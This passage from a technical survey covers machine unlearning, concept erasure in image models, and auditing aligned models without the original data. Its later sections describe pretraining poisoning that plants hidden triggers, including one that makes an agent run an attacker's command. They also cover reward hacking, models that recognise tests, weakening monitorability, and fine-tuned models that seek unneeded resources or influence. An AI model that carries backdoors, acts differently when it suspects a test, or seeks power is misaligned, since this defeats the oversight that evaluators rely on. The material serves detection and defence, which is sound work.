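Someone without D cannot build the retrained model, so they cannot measure the distance to it. Feng and colleagues also doubt that closeness to the retrained model is the right standard for generative models. Matching its weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep the content out of the outputs, because information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact text is gone.

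Researchers use small artificial cases so that they can compare a model after removal with one retrained without the removed data. TOFU, a common benchmark, fine-tunes a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Repeating the fine-tuning without 400 of them takes little compute. But facts from one short fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than facts that appeared in many forms during pretraining.

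### Examples and concepts

Unlike removing particular examples, removing a concept doesn't require identifying the training data involved, because the concept can be specified by name. For instance, a developer can try to stop a model from drawing a certain actor without first finding every picture of him in the corpus.

Identifying the target only by name leaves its boundary vague. Feng and colleagues recommend specifying which prompts the removal must cover, which nearby outputs it must preserve, and how to decide whether the target is present. For the style of Van Gogh, someone has to decide whether the model should still produce sunflowers or other painters' thick brushstrokes. For a novel, removing the text differs from removing knowledge of the plot, which a model could also have learned from reviews.

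### Named concepts in image models

Text-to-image models suit removal by name, because the name is already an input to the network. ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023), uses this to make the model its own teacher. A frozen copy predicts the noise in an unfinished picture x twice, once with the concept's name c in the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The copy in training then learns to respond to the name with

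ε(x) − η · [ ε(x, c) − ε(x) ]

where ε is the frozen copy's prediction and η sets the strength. If one number in the prediction is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", then with η = 1 the target is −0.1. This is guidance with its sign reversed, as in the section on steering diffusion models, except that training writes the effect into the weights.

UCE needs no training. Words influence the picture through cross-attention layers, in which a matrix W multiplies the numerical representation of each word. UCE looks for the new matrix that minimises

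Σ ‖ W·c − W₀·c′ ‖² + Σ ‖ W·k − W₀·k ‖²

W₀ is the old matrix, c is a concept to erase, c′ is its replacement (for example, "painting" for "Van Gogh"), and k runs over the concepts to keep. Finding the new weights is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it takes a single calculation.

Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Score Forgetting Distillation*, combine forgetting with distilling a slow diffusion model into a one-step generator. A score is the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable, and a diffusion network's noise estimate gives it after rescaling. The method compares the original model's score for class a with the new generator's score for class b:

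L(a, b) = E[ w · ‖ s_original(z, a) − s_generator(z, b) ‖² ]

Here z is a picture that the generator made for class b, with noise added, and w is a weight. The total loss is

λ · L(kept class, same class) + μ · L(replacement class, forgotten class)

The first term preserves each remaining class. The second makes the generator respond to the forgotten label as the original would to the replacement. Training alternates between two updates:

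1. The generator makes pictures, and a second network learns to remove noise from them. This network supplies s_generator.
2. The generator changes to lower the total loss.

Neither update uses real pictures. Chen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, by replacing airplanes with automobiles. Unlearning accuracy is the share of "airplane" pictures that a separate classifier does not recognise as airplanes. FID covers the other nine classes, and a lower score is better.

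| Method | Unlearning accuracy | FID | Network runs per picture | Uses real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without airplanes | 98.5% | 7.94 | 1,000 | Yes |
| ESD | 91.21% | 12.68 | 2,000 | No |
| SalUn, which changes selected weights | 99.96% | 11.25 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Score Forgetting Distillation | 99.64% | 5.35 | 1 | No |

Score Forgetting Distillation beat retraining on both FID and accuracy. Retraining without the airplanes is the ideal that unlearning tries to match, so these scores are not reliable measures of how close a model comes to it. The better FID probably owes more to distillation than to forgetting. The accuracy measures only whether the airplanes are gone. The generator now produces a car when prompted with "airplane", which a model that had never seen an airplane would have no particular reason to do.

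The method also worked well on individual people in Stable Diffusion. A celebrity detector's recognition rate for Brad Pitt fell from 60.6% to 2.5% after "a middle aged man" replaced the name. Nudity was harder to remove because many prompts can lead to it. On a set of risky prompts, the method reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 28.5% to 11.0%, while ESD reduced it to 16.9%.

### Newer image generators

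One-step generators leave no intermediate predictions to change. Choi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, treat forgetting as moving probability from the unwanted class to the others. Ordinary optimal transport requires the moved distribution to match its target exactly. The unbalanced version allows a mismatch and charges for it:

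total = cost of moving the pictures + penalty for mismatched distributions

The method first averages the features of a few hundred real pictures of the class to be forgotten to get an anchor point. Training then uses only generated pictures. If a picture's features lie within a set distance of the anchor, the loss is high and falls as they move away. Otherwise, the loss is the squared difference between the picture and the one the original generator made from the same noise.

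The mismatch penalty includes the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original. Dropping a class that made up 10% of the pictures adds only −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to this divergence, while producing pictures the original could never make makes it infinite. Probability therefore tends to move to the remaining classes rather than to meaningless noise.

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class appeared 85.5% less often with one generator and 92.4% less often with another, averaged over three classes. The FID of the remaining classes rose from 4.64 to 6.96 with the first generator and from 8.01 to 19.53 with the second. Older methods, which Choi and colleagues had to adapt to a single step, reduced the forgotten class less on average and did more damage. A fall of 85.5% leaves about one in seven of the unwanted pictures, which is far too many for a ban. The anchor also requires real examples,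 which a team may not be allowed to hold if the pictures are illegal.

Sparse autoencoders offer a more selective way to edit a model. Such a network rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, use them to produce training targets:

1. Run prompts with and without the concept through the model. Score each feature by its share of the total activation with the concept minus its share without it.
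2. Choose the cross-attention block that contains the highest-scoring feature. Keep every feature there that scores at least 20% as high.
3. Multiply the top feature by a negative number, between −5 and −9 in the tests, and the others by proportionally smaller amounts. Convert the result back into ordinary activations.
4. Train only that block to produce the corrected activations for the concept and its old activations for everything else. Then discard the autoencoder.

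The team used public autoencoders and 50 prompts that ChatGPT wrote for each concept. They tested removing nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes, and used a classifier to check whether each concept was absent. SAEUron, an earlier method, keeps its autoencoder running during generation.

| Concept absent, average of four | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL-Turbo, four steps |
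|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | Not given | Not given | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| ESD | 73.3% | 41.6% | 17.2% | 28.2% |
| UCE | 66.2% | 45.0% | 41.5% | 31.7% |
| SAEUron | 97.4% | 42.1% | 43.7% | 22.9% |
| Concept Acupuncturist | 95.4% | 89.2% | 80.0% | 69.1% |

ESD worked reasonably well on the older model but had no effect on one-step SDXL-Turbo. A published success rate is therefore weak evidence of how an edit will work on a newer model, and the edit needs retesting on the model a team uses. Classifier results can also be misleading. ESD appeared to remove parachutes from 82.8% of the four-step pictures, but Xiahou and colleagues found those pictures dense, abstract and cartoonish.

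The paper's own method removed churches from 84.4% of pictures generated in one step but parachutes from only 45.6%, perhaps because the autoencoder spreads parachutes over more features. When removing nudity, it sometimes removed the whole person. It reduced the success rate of one collection of prompts designed to recover nudity from 42.0% to 16.6%, so a determined user could still generate it.

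### Replacing the forget set

Unlearning in language models usually starts with two datasets. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training minimises

average forget loss on the forget set + average retain loss on the retain set

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so that training makes the unwanted text less likely. This loss has no lower limit, and continued training can ruin the model. NPO reduces this problem by comparing the model with its original version. RMU instead pushes the activations at one layer in a random direction whenever the model processes forget text. The retain loss serves the same purpose as replay.

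Public text can often serve as the retain set, but a good forget set may take experts months to assemble. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, had GPT-4o-mini write one from only the name of a subject:

1. List ten branches of the subject.
2. For each branch, write 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. This gives 800 points.
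3. Write five short textbook chapters on each point, split the 4,000 chapters into sentences, and keep the 20,000 longest.

They compared this set with the experts' set from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Lower accuracy means more forgetting, and random guessing gives 25%. Representation rerouting is the technique behind circuit breaking.

| Accuracy on biosecurity questions | Original model | Experts' forget set | Synthetic forget set |
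|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 67.5% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B, representation rerouting | 67.5% | 28.0% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0% | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, representation rerouting | 71.0% | 29.2% | 37.7% |

The synthetic set matched the experts' set in one case and did much worse in another. On cybersecurity, however, both sets gave accuracy near 25% in all four combinations. A quick scrape of public material is a poor alternative. One such cybersecurity set cut Mistral's scores on general tests by an average of 38% when used with RMU.

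The synthetic textbook worked better than excerpts from the novels for removing knowledge of Harry Potter. But the test used multiple-choice questions about the stories, so it measured knowledge of their content. A publisher worried about word-for-word copying would need a different test.

A forget set from another model may also miss what the target model knows, or include things that it never knew. Reveal-and-Release, from Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, has the target model write its own:

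1. Search for instructions that make the model produce relevant and varied examples of the unwanted behaviour, and save the outputs.
2. Train a small LoRA component on them, which makes the behaviour stronger. Subtract a multiple of this component from the weights.
3. Train another component on retain data and add a multiple of it, to repair the damage.
4. Subtract a newly trained forget component, and repeat steps 3 and 4 if necessary.

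The team removed three things from Llama 3 8B: toxicity, the ability to pick out people's names in a text, and the ability to write code. On the hardest toxicity prompts, the share of toxic outputs fell from 36.5% to 4.8%. Success on a set of short programming problems fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, but accuracy on school mathematics, which the team wanted to keep, also fell from 74.4% to 65.1%.

The source of the data by itself affected perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Xie and colleagues subtracted components trained either on outside data or on the model's own data, choosing strengths that gave similar toxicity. Perplexity rose from 7.2 to 10.4 with outside data but only to 7.8 with the model's own. The method still requires retain data and a way to score relevance. It also cannot remove anything its prompts don't elicit, which is a serious gap when the target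 is a rare private fact.

### SHRED: removing text without a retain set

Most of the words in a private document are not private. In "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", for example, "was born on" is ordinary English that a model should still be able to predict. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) uses such words in place of a retain set, but it still requires the text that the model should forget.

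1. **Measure.** A frozen copy of the model reads each document and records the probability of every token, given the text before it. The method skips the opening tokens, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, because low probabilities there only reflect a lack of context.
2. **Select.** In each document, mark the least probable half of the remaining tokens for forgetting. These tend to be names, dates and other specific details.
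3. **Build targets.** At each marked position, set the probability of the memorised token to zero and rescale the other likely tokens. If paraphrases must go too, also remove the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. At unmarked positions, keep the frozen copy's probabilities.
4. **Train.** Adjust the model to match these targets, using the KL divergence at every position.

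Suppose the frozen model gives "June" a probability of 0.90, "March" 0.04, "August" 0.04 and "May" 0.02. The target removes "June" and rescales the others to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The model learns to name another month while its predictions for "was born on" stay the same.

"Least probable" is relative to the rest of the document. A model that has memorised a birth date may give every part of it a high probability, but usually one slightly lower than it gives the grammatical words around it. Marking every token made the model forget more but also harmed its other abilities more, and the best results came from marking between half and three quarters of the tokens.

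The table compares SHRED with the original model and, where one exists, with a model retrained without the unwanted text. Scores run from 0 to 1. To measure what the model keeps, MUSE-News and MUSE-Books test its knowledge of similar text, Hubble tests general knowledge, and RWKU uses a mixture of general tests.

| Benchmark and target | Memory of the target: original, retrained, SHRED | What the model keeps: original, retrained, SHRED |
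|---|---|---|
| MUSE-News, BBC articles | 0.58, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.39 |
| MUSE-Books, Harry Potter chapters | 0.59, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.67, 0.75, 0.52 |
| Hubble, facts about people and things | 1.00, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.50, 0.52, 0.51 |
| RWKU, 200 famous people | 0.80, none, 0.28 | 0.64, none, 0.57 |

SHRED came close to the retrained model in what it forgot. General knowledge held up on Hubble, but knowledge of similar text fell by more than a fifth on both MUSE tests. Using a retain set did not solve this. On MUSE-Books, the best method that used one kept 0.51 and forgot less than SHRED.

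The same loss occurred on TOFU, even though SHRED's overall score for other knowledge slightly exceeded the retrained model's. The average probability of correct answers about the invented authors SHRED was supposed to keep fell from 0.99 to 0.74. In the overall score, this drop was offset by gains in knowledge of real authors and world facts, which the original fine-tuning had suppressed. A deployed model would not have the same suppressed knowledge to recover.

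In another example from Hu and colleagues, the model after unlearning gave the birth date of Majumdar, one of the invented authors, as March 25, 1951. They count this as forgotten, although the year is still correct.

SHRED removes documents much better than it removes subjects. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. Keywords from the correct answers appeared in the forget documents for 46.1% of the questions, but only one of the five matches the team inspected involved related knowledge. Most of the questions tested things the model could have learned from other documents.

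### Hidden or gone

The main objection to all of these methods is that they stop a model from expressing knowledge but don't erase it. If so, asking differently or training the model a little more should bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues noted that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo existing methods.

Rephrasing a question can be enough to reveal a fact that a model was trained to forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster, using only direct questions such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. They then asked reverse questions, such as which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and indirect questions that described the event without naming it. They counted a fact as known if any phrasing revealed it. Among the unlearning methods,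 GradDiff reverses the training loss on the data to be forgotten and trains normally on the data to be retained. JensUn trains the model towards a refusal, and JensUn++ is the team's improved version of it.

| Method | Known, direct questions | Known, direct or indirect | Known, reverse questions | Correct on other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
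| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

After RMU, reversed questions could still elicit all 25 facts from the model, even though RMU looks almost perfect when tested only with direct questions.

Relearning is a more severe test. Hu and colleagues took models trained to forget 400 TOFU answers, fine-tuned them for 200 steps on 40 of those answers, and measured how much the average probability of the correct answers rose across all 400. It rose by 0.05 in a model that had never seen the 400 answers, which is the effect of the 40 examples alone. It rose by 0.15 in the model unlearned with SHRED, 0.47 with NPO and 0.67 with RMU. So SHRED had erased much more than the other two, but its extra 0.10 suggests that some of the old knowledge remained.

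Defenders of unlearning reasonably reply that recovery does not by itself prove that knowledge was hidden, because any capable model can learn a fact from examples of it. Comparing the model with a retrained one accounts for this, but is possible only in artificial cases.

Some failures also come from a poor forget set. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions and a better retain set to the training data, the share of facts that could still be recovered with reverse questions after NPO fell from 92% to 0%. With RMU, the share barely improved, to 96%, so its failure seems to come from the method.

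Later training does not always revive what a model has forgotten. A model trained with JensUn++ to refuse questions about four topics, one after another, still scored 0% on the first three after the fourth. But the later training included none of the forgotten facts, so it was a much weaker attack than the one on SHRED.

Hiding knowledge in a model without removing it may be enough if the provider keeps the weights private, but not if the weights are released. In that case, filtering the data before pretraining gives stronger protection.

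### Losses in related knowledge

The last column of the Challenger table shows the opposite failure. Most methods reduced the model's score to zero on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. The retain set covered related topics but not the shuttle itself, so nothing in the training taught the model to keep the shuttle's history while forgetting the disaster.

A single word triggered some of the damage. With most methods, models trained on the same narrow data failed when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger". RMU affected responses to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case.

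Peleg and colleagues wrote a finer retain set to mark the boundary. It contains other facts about the shuttle, 15 groups of increasingly distant topics, questions with the same form as the forget questions, and unrelated uses of the same words. Language models wrote much of the material from public facts, so a team without the original corpus could do the same. The researchers used about half of this material for training and kept the rest, including the five most distant groups, for testing.

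JensUn++ also changes the training. It trains the model to switch to a refusal even after the first words of the true answer, keeps the model's probabilities on retain questions close to the original's, and rebalances forgetting and retention at each step. After forgetting all four topics, the Llama model still revealed 3% of the unwanted facts in at least one phrasing, down from 95%. The model's score on the closest related facts fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, while JensUn lowered it to 25.3% and GradDiff to 17.3%. Accuracy over all the retain questions fell from 53.2% to 51.6%.

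Carefully chosen data prevents most of the collateral damage, at least for small groups of well-known facts. Drawing such a boundary around a whole science seems harder. When Zhu and colleagues applied representation rerouting to Llama 3 with the experts' biosecurity set, the model's accuracy on college medicine fell from 63.0% to 43.0%.

### What a removal can support in a compliance claim

A provider can reasonably claim that its hosted model rarely produces certain content on a stated set of prompts if it publishes the prompts and the failure rate. The set should include paraphrases, reverse and indirect questions, and attempts to get around the removal. RMU's results show that an average over ordinary prompts is not enough.

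Claims about the training data itself are much weaker:

| Claim | Can unlearning without the original data support it? |
|---|---|
| The hosted model rarely produces the content on tested kinds of prompt | Yes, with the failure rate |
| The model no longer reveals whether a document was in its training data | Only weakly |
| Nobody can recover the content from released weights | No |
| The model is equivalent to one that never saw the data | No |

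Hu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell forgotten passages from text the model had never seen. A model retrained without those passages scores 0 on their test. SHRED moved the score from −99.8 to −12.2 for news articles, but only from −57.5 to −37.9 for books. A team needs a retrained model to calibrate this score.

These experiments cannot settle whether suppression counts as erasure under a law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, but they do show that the form of the replacement matters. SHRED replaces a true birth date with a false one, which is harmless for a fictional author but could create a new problem for a real person. When Peleg and colleagues asked about a real singer's private life after unlearning with NPO, the model invented a scandal. They argue that such answers are ethically and legally unacceptable, so JensUn++ makes the model refuse instead.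 However, a curious user can infer from a refusal that there was something to remove.

To make a safety claim about a dangerous subject, a provider also has to show that its tests cover the subject and not just the forget set. SHRED's small effect on cybersecurity knowledge illustrates the difference between the two.

SHRED needs the private text while it runs, so a company handling an erasure request has to carry out the unlearning before it deletes its last copy. Once that copy is deleted, the company can no longer use the text to check whether a later update has restored what the model had memorized.

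## Checking the result when there is no original data to compare with

A team without the corpus cannot compare its aligned model with one retrained on cleaner data. It can compare it with the original model, so before changing anything it should save a copy of the weights or, for a hosted model, a large set of outputs. A full check answers four questions:

1. **Did the target behaviour improve?** Score both models on prompts kept out of the alignment data, using a reward or judge that played no part in the alignment.
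2. **What else changed?** Compare the new model with the original on probabilities, quality, variety and ability.
3. **Does the change last?** Train a copy a little further on ordinary data and repeat the tests.
4. **What could the tests have missed?** Work out how common a fault could be without appearing, look for hidden triggers, and check whether the model behaves differently when it suspects a test.

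### Did the target behaviour improve?

The reward used in alignment is a poor measure of the result because the outputs may exploit its errors, a problem known as reward hacking. A second reward model is a better check because, although it also makes errors, alignment has not favoured outputs that exploit them. This second model should come from a different model family and be trained on different preference data, since related reward models share biases.

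The judge model needs checking too. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used Llama 3.3 70B to label the answers of two smaller models. When an answer took a clear position, the labels matched those of independent reviewers 96% of the time, but on medical advice the judge detected only 77% of answers known to be harmful. One of the tested models, Llama 3.1 8B, was from the same family as the judge, although the paper describes the judge as coming from a different family than both.

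Kaplan argues that if the same judge scores a model before and after a change, the judge's biases cancel out unless the change falls in its blind spots. This is reasonable when the change is unrelated to the judge, but the argument fails when the judge supplied the reward, because training pushes the model towards those blind spots.

Part of any difference between two test results is noise. Kaplan measured this noise with a null test, which samples the same model twice and compares the results. With 30 questions in six wordings each, two samples of one model typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point improvement on such a test may be noise. The smallest change the test would usually detect ranged from about 3 points, for a model that nearly always gave the good answer, to about 11 points, for models whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes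 four times as many questions. Adding wordings helps less than adding questions, because answers to the same question tend to agree.

### What else changed?

A team can use **KL divergence**, which some replay methods use as a penalty, to check how far the aligned model has moved from the original. They can estimate it by comparing the probabilities the two models assign to saved outputs from the original model.

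In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) used this measure on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems. One version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems, but the log probability of the original model's solutions fell by 0.111 per token, or about 10% of each token's probability, under the first version and by almost nothing under the second.

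Measuring divergence from the original model on its saved outputs is less useful for finding new faults. Suppose the aligned model answers as before 99% of the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer that the original never gave. The divergence is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01 for a whole answer, which is easy to overlook. Sampling from the aligned model and reading the outputs to which the original assigns the lowest probability would find such answers sooner. The measurement also misses any subject that the saved prompts did not cover.

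**Image-quality distances** such as FID normally compare generated pictures with real ones. Pictures from the original model can replace the real ones, but the score then measures change and not quality. It counts the original's distorted hands as correct and penalises a model that draws them better. FID compares the averages and spreads of features computed by a separate network. For a single feature with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

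(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

If the feature's standard deviation s is 1 and one picture in a thousand contains something that shifts the feature by 5, the feature adds less than 0.0002 to the FID. FID can therefore detect a general loss of quality but not a rare forbidden picture. Computing FID between two batches from the unchanged original model shows how much of the score is noise.

**Diversity** is usually measured as the average distance between several outputs for the same prompt. A score below the original model's suggests that the model's range of outputs has narrowed. But random noise is also diverse, so the score means little without a check on quality. Some narrowing is also desirable, as when more answers to an arithmetic problem agree on the right number.

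**Ability benchmarks** may include questions the model saw in pretraining, and without the corpus nobody can check. Comparing the aligned model with the original does not remove this contamination. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and solves 60% of the rest, for a score of 72. If alignment cuts its success on the rest to 50%, the score falls only to 65, so a ten-point loss of ability shows up as a seven-point drop. A drop could also mean only that the model has forgotten memorised answers.

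Test questions written after the model's release are the best remedy for contamination. Changing the names and numbers in old questions also helps, since a memorised answer will then be wrong. Sheikh added 59 problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition, though some may predate the end of the model's training. Replay data generated by the model can also add contamination, because a model sometimes reproduces questions it was trained on.

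An overall score can miss unwanted changes in behaviour that are concentrated in one area. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not move even though two had clearly shifted. Test settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers, and tested each copy with and without step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan measured "self-interest" as how much less often a copy turned down resources or influence that its task did not need, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

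| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical advice, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked normal with reasoning on, although readings of its internal activations had shifted steadily. Turning reasoning off exposed the change. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler still seemed to hide some of it. These results come from one small model, but operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so testing with reasoning on and off is a precaution that takes little extra work.

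### Does the change last?

A model that passes every test on the day its alignment ends may fail after the next update. O'Brien and colleagues' finding that ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking is one example. For removed knowledge, the relearning test uses some of the forgotten material. The test here uses data unrelated to the alignment, since that is what a customer or a later team is likely to add:

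1. Copy the aligned model, and train the copy on a few thousand everyday instructions at a typical learning rate.
2. Train a second copy for a short time at a higher rate, as a stress test.
3. Put the original model through the same training, to separate a fragile alignment from damage that any model would suffer.
4. Repeat the earlier tests on all of them.

Sheikh's September 2026 study shows why this matters. Sheikh first trained the models on their own solutions using LoRA adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier, then trained the same adapters for one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions. The stress test used 20 updates at three times the learning rate. A third version was trained on the same 579 problems as the repeated version, but with a new solution each time. The table shows accuracy on 221 held-out problems.

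| Training | Before further training | One pass, same adapter | Stress test, same adapter | Stress test, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | Not run |
| 579 solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| 579 problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.3% |

The version with new solutions did not degrade, so the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from having few problems. When training makes many passes over a small alignment dataset, having the model write a fresh answer for each pass may be safer, though Sheikh tested reasoning, not refusals or values. Fresh solutions did not prevent the damage when the task was an arithmetic skill that the base model lacked.

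Merging the old adapter into the weights and starting a new one also protected the repeated version during the pass over everyday instructions, where it scored 96.2%, but only partly protected it in the stress test. KL divergence would not have reliably predicted which versions were fragile. Sheikh made another version whose outputs had moved three quarters as far from the original's as the fragile version's had, and it survived both stress tests.

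Five updates of reasoning training reversed 98% of the loss caused by the stress test, so a team that finds such damage may need only a brief repair with its saved alignment data. Replaying the original solutions as 6.25% of each batch prevented the damage in a milder test and reduced it in the harsher ones. The effect had the same direction in every run on mathematics. In the stress test, however, its size ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points, and nothing Sheikh measured beforehand predicted it, so one successful run is weak evidence that an alignment will last.

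### What could the tests have missed?

A fault can be too rare to appear. If a harmful output occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none appear in 3,000 trials, the rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. For n trials with no harmful outputs, the upper limit is about 3/n. A single harmful output in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

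At a limit of 0.1%, a service that answers a million requests a day could still produce up to 1,000 harmful outputs daily. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only 77%, as Kaplan's did for medical advice, the limit rises to 0.13%. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts also provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials, because a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again.

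The calculation also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose the model always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in 10,000 of the test prompts. A sample of 3,000 prompts would have a 26% chance of including such a request. If the test leaves out that kind of request, running more trials will not reveal the fault.

An attacker can create this kind of fault by poisoning the training data, that is, planting documents that teach a model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it when the text included 250 such documents,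 but the attack failed with 100.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the poisoning. The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. Since anyone can publish web pages, a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant documents without requiring many more of them.

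Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a trigger survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then used clean data to turn the resulting models into agents that type commands on a computer. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. Larger models were more vulnerable.

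Standard tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and almost never ran the command without the trigger. The attack also rarely worked on the base models until they had learned the chat format. A team that tests a base model and then does its own post-training therefore has to test the resulting model too.

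Other kinds of poison seem to fade. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planted discussions that made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This effect may fade more than a secret trigger because ordinary post-training examples can shift a general preference, but don't contain the trigger and so can't correct the response to it.

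A team with the corpus could at least search it for suspicious documents, but might still miss them because the most effective ones in Hu and colleagues' tests read like ordinary technical writing.

### Looking for a trigger without the data

With the weights, a team can look for traces of a trigger in the model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a second, public model that they assume to be clean:

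1. Train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts, and measure how far their activations differ.
3. Read the prompts with the largest differences for clues to the trigger.

The clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour, so the two models diverge near the trigger. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts for eight planted backdoors. The top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. A random order scored about 0.02 or less.

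The method needs test prompts that come near the trigger, and the team added a few groups of these by hand. None of the eight backdoors came from pretraining. If the poisoned data is on the public web, the supposedly clean model may have learned the backdoor too, and the difference between the two models could disappear.

*Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, February 2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with public weights. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the scanner recovers triggers by making the model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, so it may fail if the model has memorised little. They found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

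In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identifies part of a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The method still worked on 12 of 14 models whose attacker had left the early layers unchanged. It worked on 0 of 16 when the attacker left more layers unchanged and disguised them.

All three methods can find some backdoors, but a clean result does not show that the model has none. In the benchmark *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. A team that cannot rule out a trigger can still limit the damage, for example by requiring approval before an agent runs a command.

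### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Monitoring its behaviour in real use could catch what the test missed, but results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

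Many models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Depending on the model, a random test was rated as more test-like than a random real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best. Models may represent the difference even when they aren't asked about it, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the activations of any of the six models it studied.

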